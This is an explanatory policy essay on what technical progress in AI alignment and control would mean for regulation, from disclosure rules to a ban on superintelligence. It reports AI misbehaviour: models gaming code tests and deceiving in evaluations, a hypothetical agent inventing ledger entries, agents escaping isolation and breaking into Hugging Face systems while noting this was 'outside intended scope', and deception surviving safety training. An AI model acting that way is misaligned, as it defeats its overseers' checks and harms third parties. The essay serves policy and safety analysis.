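# How technical progress on AI alignment and control should bear on policy positions

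## Alignment, control and the policies that depend on them

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Many positions on AI policy, from mandatory testing to a ban on the most powerful systems, rest partly on the claim that nobody yet knows how to do this for very capable AI. If researchers found a way, some of those positions would lose their main justification, while others would keep most of their support. Governments would have to work out which positions still held, probably using evidence mostly from the companies they regulate.

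### How developers train AI models

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model contains billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a given input. A training algorithm sets these numbers, rather than engineers choosing them by hand. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next word in an enormous amount of human-written text, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct word slightly more likely. Further training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a person, an automatic check or another AI model.

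No line of code specifies what an AI model will do when a user asks for medical advice. Developers do write down how they want a model to behave. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a long document that it calls a constitution. But such a document affects the model only through training. To find out what the model has actually learned from it, developers test the model, watch it work, or try to interpret the numbers inside it.

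The two kinds of training have raised different concerns among researchers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts that in 2019 leading computer scientists were still debating whether AI could ever learn to understand human values, because the most impressive systems of the time learned by trial and error alone. AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about people. Pretraining on human text eased that worry, since a model has to learn a good deal about what people care about to predict what they write. Reinforcement learning then grew in importance again. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that early models trained heavily with it gave cause for concern, citing Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to game the tests meant to check its code and the high rates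 of deception that OpenAI's o1 showed in evaluations.

Suppose, for example, that a bookkeeper asks an AI agent, a model that can use software and carry out tasks by itself, to make a company's ledger agree with its bank statement. The agent could honestly find the missing invoice, or it could more quickly close the gap by adding an invented entry labeled "adjustment". If the grader in training compared only the two totals, both methods earned the same score, and the quicker one may have earned it more often. An agent that goes on to invent entries in real use is misaligned, because it pursues matching totals when the bookkeeper and the developer wanted correct books. It need not be malicious or conscious to be misaligned, and it may be excellent at accounting. By contrast, an agent that merely misread the bank statement would have made an ordinary error.

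This training failure is usually called reward hacking, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines as finding ways to receive high rewards "without actually achieving the intended outcome".

If the bookkeeper instead asks for the false entry in order to steal, and the agent supplies it, the problem is misuse, because the agent has done what its user asked. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists misuse separately from misalignment. The case also shows that calling an agent "aligned" is incomplete without specifying with whom, since an agent can serve its user while breaking its developer's rules, or serve both at everyone else's expense.

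### Alignment and control

Alignment concerns what a system aims at, while control means safeguards that prevent serious harm even if it aims at the wrong thing. The bookkeeper's firm could let the agent read the ledger but not write to it, have a second AI system check every proposed entry, and require a person to approve anything above a certain sum. The agent might still tend to invent entries, but these safeguards would keep them out of the books.

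AI companies use both. OpenAI's August 2026 account of its practice lists three safeguards: alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely; monitoring, which detects them; and security measures, which limit what a system can reach. The last two are control in the sense used here. In OpenAI's monitoring, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most serious kind of alert, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within a further 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers.

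Safeguards like these can fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during cybersecurity tests the company ran with some protections reduced, its models got past the barriers meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Monitoring also relies on the reasoning that models write out before they act, but research, including work at Anthropic, has found this reasoning to be an unreliable guide to a model's goals (Fortune, 2026).

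People disagree about how far control is a separate line of defense from alignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, described control as a second layer. He argued that even a fairly misaligned model might do useful research under tight enough safeguards, at least up to some level of capability. One commenter replied that the layers are less independent than they look, because developers usually retrain a model on the misbehavior that safeguards catch, which in effect makes the safeguards part of training. If that retraining teaches the model to avoid detection, both layers weaken.

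Alignment, where a developer has achieved it, is a property of the model and stays with it when it is copied, while control depends on safeguards at the place where the model runs. Someone who steals a model or downloads a published one gets the weights without the monitoring and access restrictions. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept a strong control argument for a model that stays inside one company's data center but reject the same argument for a model that anyone may copy.

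Alignment and control both get harder as systems become more capable, and would be hardest for superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. People could not simply check such a system's work, because they would often be unable to tell good work from bad. Researchers therefore hope to use trusted AI systems to oversee more capable ones, an approach they call scalable oversight. The main technical disagreement behind the strictest policy proposals is whether this approach will work for systems far beyond human ability.

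### Policy positions, from few rules to a ban

The least restrictive position leaves AI to existing law and developers' own judgment. President Trump took roughly this view in September 2026, when he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Its supporters assume either that developers can fix alignment failures as they appear or that losing the lead would do more harm than the failures. The best technical argument for the first assumption comes from Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who was arguing about research priorities rather than regulation. He thinks alignment is easier than people expected "because we can fail at it many times and still be OK". New models are expensive and improve on old ones only gradually, so he expects that none will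 gain a decisive advantage over everyone else before its faults are discovered.

The next policy is disclosure and incident reporting, which requires developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to tell the authorities when something goes wrong, but does not require them to get permission to proceed. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI largely take this approach, and OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 explaining how its practices fit them. Supporters assume that outsiders cannot currently tell how well alignment is going, and that failures will come early and be small enough for the reports to be useful.

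In its October 2026 policy paper, OpenAI urged governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. Supporters of testing before release assume that tests will reveal any misalignment serious enough to matter. That assumption is hard to meet if a model can recognize a test and behave differently during it.

Under licensing, a developer may not train or release a powerful model until an authority has approved it. Supporters assume that developers could align their systems to an acceptable standard but will not spend what it takes unless the law requires it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made the general argument for regulation in these terms. According to Transformer, he said that safe AI was possible but that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match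 the risk that society accepts from nuclear reactors. By October 2026, The Information had published an article on his view under a more pessimistic headline, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. If alignment is impossible, no developer could obtain a license that requires proof of it, and the policy would amount to a ban.

Limits on computing power cap the computation used to train a model, or the number of advanced chips in one place. Those who favor them assume that alignment is falling behind capability and that nobody can measure the gap well enough to regulate it directly. Computation is easier to track because inspectors can check the chips, buildings and electricity it requires. But developers keep learning to get more out of the same hardware, so a fixed cap permits more capable systems every year.

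A conditional pause stops development beyond some point until developers meet a stated condition. Its supporters assume that alignment is unsolved but within reach, and that people will be able to recognize a solution when they have one. Parts of the idea have support inside the industry. OpenAI has said it will advocate international standards for "determining when and how development should slow or stop". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but that documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power remain an aspiration.

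The strictest position is a ban on building superintelligence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the subject for two decades. It argues that progress will not stop at human level, and that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. It expects human extinction if they are built with anything like today's methods. People who support a ban on these grounds assume that no available method would align superintelligence with human survival, and that the first serious failure would leave nobody able to try again. Garriga-Alonso disputes the second assumption, and this is perhaps the most important factual disagreement between the two ends of the range.

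How long supporters want a ban to last depends on how far away they think a solution is. *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records a debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *The Problem*, said that aligning superintelligence is beyond current human institutions "or their close neighbors". His opponent, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, signaled strong disagreement. Other proposals, such as the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, would lift the ban once certain conditions were met. Such a ban differs from a conditional pause mainly in how much it stops and how hard the conditions are to meet.

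These assumptions differ in more than how optimistic they are. Someone who thinks alignment is quite achievable may want licensing for that very reason, because the law can require a method once it exists. Some people also support strict rules for reasons that have little to do with alignment, such as preventing misuse, and others oppose strict rules because they distrust the governments that would enforce them.

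### Three open questions

Whether a technical solution would justify changing policy depends partly on how much danger a mostly successful method would leave. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) was about 90% confident that current systems already try to do what their developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases. He nonetheless thought that misalignment in the remaining few cases carried a more than 10% risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. On those estimates, a policymaker who relaxed the rules because alignment was "mostly solved" would have misunderstood how much risk remained.

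Researchers have made real progress on known faults, but this does not show that a solution to alignment exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery of users. The agents' best methods reduced the faults significantly and beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the experiment covered faults that public benchmarks already measure. In the same year, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A new model can turn out worse than its maker expected even if training methods have improved on every published measure.

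Policymakers still have to decide what to do with claims they cannot check. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Weeks later, OpenAI paused for the second time in three months, by Condon's count, after its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. Anthropic's statement may well have been accurate, but a legislator deciding whether to require every developer to pause would have needed to know whether it was, and most of the evidence was inside the company.

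## What it would mean for alignment or control to be solved

A developer that announces its next model is aligned could mean that its method works on today's models, that the method will keep working once models exceed human ability, that the method is practical for it to use, that all relevant developers use it, or that society is safe from AI. People use "solved" for all five claims, and someone with good evidence for one may have almost none for another.

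### Five readings of one announcement

In the weakest sense of "solved", the developer has tested a current model and found that it does what the developer intends. A firm could then let the model keep its books with less supervision. But the developer still wouldn't know how the next, more capable model will behave, or how this one behaves when someone tries to make it misbehave. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), most AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to demonstrate what a system "cannot be made to do". By that standard, the 0.1% of tests that a model fails matter more than the 99.9% it passes.

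The announcement would mean much more if the method also worked on models more capable than humans, whose work people could not reliably check. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* warns against treating progress on aligning today's products as progress on aligning superintelligence, partly because a strongly superhuman agent might know about an experiment and fake the data. One commenter on it preferred to distinguish "local" alignment, which holds within a known range of conditions, from "asymptotic" alignment, where confidence in a system grows as it does more work. Another saw no evidence that current methods would fail to carry over, and suggested that each generation of models might hold its principles more deeply than the last. The experiment that would settle this requires a superintelligent model, so nobody can run it yet.

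The developer might instead mean that it can align the model without ruining its business. Researchers call the extra time and money that alignment takes the alignment tax. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, argues that the tax has to be low enough, given the actual competition, that nobody loses control of their systems. A method that adds six months might be acceptable for a developer with a two-year lead but far too slow in a close race. The announcement would show that one company could bear the tax, but not whether a poorer or less careful rival would.

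No single developer can ensure that all relevant developers use the method. Carlsmith's definition of solving the problem allows for one developer to have a safe superintelligence while someone else's rogue system is already loose. Adoption is also the part that governments can influence most, for example through licensing.

Finally, the public might hear the announcement as a promise that people will be safe, but no fact about one model could establish that. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that even aligned systems can do serious harm once they interact with each other and with human institutions.

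Carlsmith's definition requires more than success on today's models but much less than a safe society. He counts the problem as solved if people have built superintelligent agents, can safely use their main beneficial abilities, and have not ended up with rogue AIs as the dominant actors on the planet. If people can safely use such agents only for mathematics, say, or only in extremely restrictive environments, he counts the problem as handled. If they never build the agents, he counts it as avoided. A solution need not be permanent or work for the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build, because he expects the first safe superintelligence to help with its successors.

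These differences matter for how a law is worded. In a 2026 statement that Großmann quotes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says it wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Under Carlsmith's definition, that condition could be met even while a reckless competitor was weeks away from disaster.

### Why a control solution is narrower

A developer that announced "our next model is under control" would be making a smaller claim. The developer would support it by comparing what the model can do with what the safeguards can stop.

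In the bookkeeper's firm, a second AI checks every entry the agent proposes. Engineers could test this safeguard by telling the agent to try to sneak false entries past the checker and counting how many got through. If none did, the firm would have good evidence that the safeguard works for that agent, with that checker and those permissions. But a more capable agent might forge an invoice that the checker accepts, so the engineers would have to repeat the test with each stronger model. They would also have to repeat it if they gave the same agent access to the firm's email.

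An alignment method might carry over to stronger models, although that also needs evidence. A control result gives no reason to expect the same safeguards to work on a stronger model, because it only compares them with the capabilities of the model tested. Policymakers should therefore read "control is solved" as "solved up to a stated level of capability, in a stated setting", and expect the claim to stop applying when either changes.

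### What a model could be aligned with

A developer has to specify not only whom a model is aligned with but also what it is aligned with, such as the person's instructions or interests. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes six possible targets. Suppose a man with a gambling problem tells an AI agent to get his bank balance as high as possible by Friday.

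| Target | What the agent might do for the gambler | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions: what he tells it to do | Take out a loan in his name, which raises the balance | People get what they literally asked for, like King Midas |
| Expressed intentions: what he means | Look for ways to make him richer without new debts | Intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful |
| Revealed preferences: what his behavior suggests he prefers | Place bets, as he usually does | People choose things that harm them, and many different preferences could explain the same behavior |
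| Informed preferences: what he would want if rational and informed | Skip the bets he would reject if he understood the odds | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt himself or others |
| Interests: what is objectively best for him | Block the betting sites | What benefits one person, such as stealing, may wrong another |
| Values: what the agent morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Also consider what he owes his family | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

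An agent that blocks the betting sites serves the man's interests but defies his instructions, so whether it counts as aligned depends on the target. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also raises the question of whether other people's preferences and well-being should count, or only the user's. Gabriel favored principles that combine several targets, such as letting people direct an agent freely unless the result would harm someone else. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes treating values as the criteria people use to make choices, when those criteria are more than a means to something else. Developers could then ask people about particular choices they had made.

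The purpose of a policy determines how much of this a policymaker has to settle. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist aim, tying AI to some plausible account of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist aim, finding the best values for a whole society or the world. Someone who supports a ban to prevent extinction needs only the minimalist aim, because none of the six targets, on any ordinary understanding, would have the agent kill everybody. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that aiming a very capable AI at anything looked harder to him than deciding where to aim it.

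Gabriel doubted, though, that engineers could solve the technical problem first and later add whatever values people chose. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize a single score, so it suits moral theories about producing the most good better than theories on which people have rights that hold even when violating them would do more good overall. A technical solution might therefore favor some values over others, even if its inventors didn't intend it to.

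### Whether the target is too vague

Großmann first claims that alignment has no well-defined target. If people infer misalignment from bad outcomes, the argument goes, they can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards, and no evidence could show that a system had been aligned. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If transformers later did great harm, a test based on consequences would classify the AI as misaligned even though it had done exactly what its makers wanted. Negligence law avoids this hindsight problem by judging an action on what people could have known at the time, and Großmann wants alignment judged the same way, against a target fixed in advance.

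Defining the target of alignment is hard because people disagree about values, and their behavior is incomplete evidence of what they want. Their values also change, and AI may help to change them. If talking to AI systems every day makes people more willing to let AI decide things, the systems will have shifted the standard people judge them by.

This is a strong argument against claims to have aligned a model with "human values", but a much weaker one against claims to have aligned it with narrow targets. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, one of them wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and went ahead because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing it. Großmann quotes this message from an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The target was clear enough for the agent to state it. A regulator could write down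 similar targets, such as never breaking into outside systems and never deceiving the people who supervise the model, without settling what a good life is.

On the broader questions, Gabriel replies that nobody needs to find the one true morality. People who disagree can still look for a fair process for choosing principles and align AI with the result. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. It does, but that helps because societies have much more practice at arguing about procedures than at agreeing on values. People who disagree about taxes, for example, accept laws they voted against because they accept the election.

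### Whether anyone could guarantee alignment

Großmann's second claim is that even with a precise target, nobody can in general build or certify a system that will meet it across open-ended conditions. The mathematical support concerns certification. *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026), by independent researcher Ayushi Agarwal, considers procedures that examine an AI system and declare it aligned or misaligned. Ideally, such a procedure would never certify a misaligned system (soundness), never reject an aligned one (completeness), and finish in a time that grows only polynomially with the system's size (tractability). Agarwal argues that no procedure can do all three for a broad class of systems over an unlimited range of inputs, although it can do any two.

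A toy example shows part of the reason. A system has one adjustable number, *θ*, between 0 and 1. Given an input *x* in the same range, it answers 1 if *x* is greater than *θ* and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it answers 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means that *θ* is at most 0.05. A tester tries the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A system with *θ* = 0.04 is aligned and one with *θ* = 0.06 is not, but both answer 1 on all nine tests, so a tester who must never pass a misaligned system has to reject both.

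More tests reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Any *n* tests leave some untested interval at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that interval, the tester wrongly rejects a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide. With nine tests, this minimum width is 0.05, and in the example the rejected range consists of every aligned system with *θ* above zero.

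This argument assumes a tester who sees only the system's answers. A tester who could look up *θ* would know whether the system was aligned. Interpretability researchers hope to do something similar, but a real model has billions of numbers, and Agarwal's other theorem concerns how hard it is to compute with them. Checking even simple properties of a basic type of neural network is NP-complete, so no method can be fast on every such network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For systems that can run any program, the problem is undecidable, because Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. Agarwal notes that this last result does not strictly apply to the language models companies deploy, because they have fixed limits on input length and numerical precision.

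*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about certifying highly capable general systems. Großmann also cites results that bear on control. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) showed that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no algorithm can determine in every case, during operation, whether an action will cause harm. Ball and colleagues (2026) constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

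These theorems have less practical significance than their titles suggest. They show that no procedure succeeds on every member of a large class, but the systems on which it fails may be ones nobody would build. Engineers can also choose a design they know how to check. For example, if software restricts an agent to a list of approved actions, an inspector can verify that software without understanding the model, but would still have to consider what the approved actions could do in combination. Most importantly, a developer could succeed in aligning a model but be unable to prove it, which would be a serious problem for a regulator even though the model was aligned.

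Großmann accepts that the results are worst-case and that narrow problems may be solvable. The case against building an aligned system relies more on experiments. Gao and colleagues (2023), whom Großmann cites, found that as a system is optimized harder for an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, its true performance first improves and then declines. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that deceptive strategies could survive several kinds of safety training. These findings concern particular methods, and better methods could avoid the same failures.

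Agarwal notes that exact solvers can still verify moderate-sized components, such as machine controllers, if people accept that the check may take very long. Faster tools can give guarantees, but only for a limited range of inputs. When Agarwal tried one on a network with just 32 hidden units, it certified regions covering up to 49% of the relevant inputs and was inconclusive at 64% or above. Modern language models are vastly larger, so anyone who offers a guarantee about one should say which inputs it covers.

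One reply to the impossibility results is to prove safety relative to a model of the world rather than absolutely. In the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) call Guaranteed Safe AI, engineers write a mathematical model of how the world responds to the system's actions and a specification of what must not happen. A verifier then quantifies how safe the system is according to that model. Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. For example, an AI might help a drug company improve a protein interaction that is harmless as far as anyone knows, and a new pathogen might later turn out to rely on nearly the same interaction. No world model built before the pathogen appeared would have included it. Guarantees of this kind look most useful where the surroundings are simple enough to model, and a general-purpose assistant works in surroundings that are far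 from simple.

Another reply is that approximate alignment may be good enough. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that the mathematical barriers remain even if people tolerate a small margin of error. But those barriers apply to proving that a system stays within the margin. They do not rule out a regulator accepting a small chance that the verdict is wrong, which Agarwal identifies as the basis of all current evaluations.

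Großmann's more practical answer is that rare failures add up. A model that fails once in a million tasks and does a hundred million tasks a day fails a hundred times a day. Auditors can probably cope if each failure is a false entry in a ledger, but a hundred failures a day would be intolerable if any one of them could let a model copy itself beyond anyone's reach. Whether approximate alignment is enough therefore depends on both the failure rate and the worst damage a single failure could do. Control can reduce the damage even when alignment cannot reduce the rate any further.

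### What researchers mean when they disagree

Some of the public disagreement over whether alignment is solved comes from people answering different questions. Garriga-Alonso comes closest to saying it is solved. Transformer reported that he left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. His view covers future models as well as current ones, because he expects developers to keep correcting mistakes as models gradually improve.

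In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and lead author on the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He had found current models more aligned than he expected, and he was optimistic about scalable oversight. A policymaker could accept his estimate in full and still want strict rules, because even a 5% chance of extinction is a serious risk.

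Leike and Hubinger, both at Anthropic, are more worried about models that exceed human ability. Leike told Transformer early in 2026 that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. He also warned that alignment has not been solved just because it is solvable. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, Hubinger wrote that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but he thought the full problem might be as hard as the Apollo program.

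Hubinger's reasons show which evidence would change his mind. Early in 2024 he put a 5–10% chance on pretraining alone producing a catastrophically misaligned model, then lowered it to 1–5% after results from larger models did not support this concern. His largest worry in 2024, at 20–25%, was reinforcement learning on long tasks such as running a company, where gaining money and influence helps a model score well. In late 2025 he still considered this the most concerning route, because developers had done too little of such training for anyone to learn much from it. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disagreed, arguing that researchers had already learned something about the hard part from current training, namely that intelligence does not always look like ruthless optimization. The commenter is right that this is evidence, but it would be stronger if it came from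 models that had been through the training Hubinger fears.

By September 2026 Hubinger was stating his concern more bluntly. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. This warning is compatible with his earlier praise for current models because it concerns systems that do not exist yet. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that same week, wrote that without more robust alignment he expected people to lose control of superintelligence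 permanently.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, shares the concern about very superhuman models but puts more weight on how much effort developers make. He told Transformer that basic methods for overseeing models had worked better than he expected, but that developers had put less work into them than he had hoped. He has written that international coordination and heavy investment could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Russell's argument for regulation is similar. Both see a working method as only part of a solution, because companies would still have to pay for it and use it.

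Yudkowsky and Soares are the furthest from thinking alignment is solved. For them and their co-authors in Bensinger and colleagues, solving it means finding a method that works on superintelligence. Yet Soares wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* that people misunderstood him if they attributed his pessimism to the purely technical difficulty. A big reason was that almost nobody seemed to be working on the problems he considered central.

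## The argument for loosening policy after a technical solution

Suppose researchers found a method that made even superintelligent systems do what their developers intended, at a price developers could afford, and governments accepted the evidence for it. Someone who wanted fewer rules could then argue against a particular restriction from four premises:

1. The main justification for the restriction is the risk of misaligned AI.
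2. The technical solution removes that risk.
3. The restriction has real costs.
4. Nothing else justifies the restriction.

If all four are true, governments should loosen the restriction, provided that restrictions need a justification. The AI researcher Nora Belrose stated that presumption strongly in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She argued that governments do not pause most new technologies, so people who want a moratorium on AI bear the burden of proof. A commenter replied that most technologies carry practically no risk of catastrophe, and that anyone who sees a significant risk in AI has already met most of the burden. That reply holds only while the risk remains, so Belrose's presumption would be much harder to resist after a real solution.

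Aligned AI would still pose dangers such as misuse and concentrated power, and whether a restriction has any other justification depends on these dangers. The other three premises are about misalignment and the restrictions themselves, and they are more plausible for some policies than for others.

### Which policies depend on the risk of misalignment

Most AI policies have several reasons behind them, and a method for aligning models with their developers' intentions would affect only some of those reasons.

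| Policy | Reasons that come from misalignment | Other reasons | What a solution would do to the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Outsiders learn when models misbehave | Outsiders also learn about misuse and security breaches | Weaken it slightly; developers could still report whether they use the method |
| Testing before release | Testers may catch a misaligned model before the public uses it | Testers also measure dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons | Weaken it; tests for dangerous abilities would matter as much as before |
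| Licensing | Developers cannot release models they have failed to align | Regulators can require security against theft and misuse | Strengthen it if some developers would otherwise skip the method |
| Compute limits | Capability grows more slowly while alignment research catches up | Society gets more time to adapt | Remove the main reason for a general cap, but not for keeping track of chips |
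| Limits on open weights | Nobody can recall a misaligned model after publication | Users can strip out a model's safeguards | Weaken it; the case would rest mostly on misuse |
| Liability | Developers have a financial reason to prevent misaligned behavior | Victims get compensation, whatever the cause | Strengthen it, because skipping a known precaution is easier to call negligent |
| A pause | Researchers get time to solve alignment | Governments get time to prepare for other effects of AI | Remove the main reason for many supporters, though not all |
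| Public funding of safety research | Companies may invest too little in alignment | Companies may also neglect other safety problems | Weaken it for finding a method; strengthen it for checking and cheapening one |

The argument for loosening is strongest against a ban on superintelligence when the ban's supporters fear misalignment, as Bensinger and colleagues do. They support a ban because they consider today's methods inadequate, and a method that worked on superintelligence would remove that reason.

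Other people want delay for more than one reason. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its plan would also force AI labs to be more transparent and would spread power across more companies and countries. Solving alignment in 2030 would remove part of the case for waiting another ten years, but it would not spread power more widely.

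*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) is mainly about the risk of people losing control of AI. Carlsmith guesses that the risks of bioweapons and mass unemployment strengthen the case for restraint, and he thinks the risk of concentrated power could strengthen or weaken it. He also points out that a government unconvinced by alignment risks might join an international agreement to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. A breakthrough in alignment would give that government no reason to leave.

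The argument for loosening applies only partly to compute limits. David Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argued that governments can stop AI by targeting the chips. After a technical solution, a regulator that had tracked chips to enforce a pause might no longer need to stop anyone from training a powerful model, but it could use the same records to find where somebody might be training one without the new method.

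The case for loosening policy on open-weight models depends heavily on whether alignment survives further training. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, and a fraudster could use the method that aligned it with its developer's intentions to align it just as precisely with their own. A control solution would help even less, because people who download the model can run it without the developer's monitoring.

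### Whether the solution would remove the risk

A method reduces the risk only from systems whose developers use it. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If four adopt a method that cuts each one's chance to 0.1%, the total falls to about 10%, nearly all of it from the fifth developer.

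Customers would give developers some reason to use the method, since few firms would keep paying for a bookkeeping agent that invented ledger entries. But customers notice frequent faults much more readily than rare ones, and a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought the product. So developers might adopt whatever made their models more reliable in everyday use and do less to guard against the rare disaster that the strictest policies are meant to prevent.

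In that case the solution would remove the risk only as long as the law required developers to use it. Engineers have known for more than a century how to kill the bacteria that cause cholera in drinking water, and tap water in rich countries now almost never spreads the disease. Water companies still need rules on disinfection, because those rules are part of the reason the water is safe. Likewise, before loosening an AI restriction, a policymaker would have to ask whether developers would keep using the method without the restriction.

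This objection supports only restrictions that get developers to use the method. A ban that stopped all developers equally, including those with aligned systems, would not lead more of them to use the method.

### What restrictions cost

The greatest harm that critics attribute to restriction is that it delays the benefits of safe superintelligence, especially in medicine. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. He assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If launching it had a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, launching would still raise life expectancy as long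 as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* was below about 97%.

That figure compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows safety to improve over time, waiting is often the best choice in his model, though usually for less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. He counts only the interests of people alive today. Someone who also cared about future generations would accept a longer delay to avoid extinction, but not an unlimited one, because delay also postpones protection against other catastrophes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the dangers of a superintelligent system against the protection it could provide from bioweapons, nuclear weapons and malicious AI.

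Carlsmith concludes that delaying superintelligence by another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. This holds even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both the average person's risk of death, which he puts at 0.75% a year (Bostrom uses 2.5%), and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, which he puts at 0.1% a year. He thinks researchers could easily reduce misalignment risk by the required amount each year for several years, though maybe not for decades.

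These estimates support the argument for loosening in the situation it describes. Once a method had brought the risk from misalignment close to zero, another year of waiting could hardly reduce it by even 0.1 points, while people would go on dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure. But this harm comes only from policies that delay superintelligence. A duty to report incidents does not keep drugs from patients. A cap that held back only models somewhat better than existing ones would probably also cause few deaths in the short run, since Bostrom expects clinical trials to slow the medical benefits of systems that fall short of superintelligence.

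Belrose was more worried that a world body strong enough to enforce a global pause could become a permanent tyranny. In the discussion after her essay, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if such a pause worked, compared with 1–2% for an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment. A critic objected that treaties had mostly contained nuclear weapons without producing a world government.

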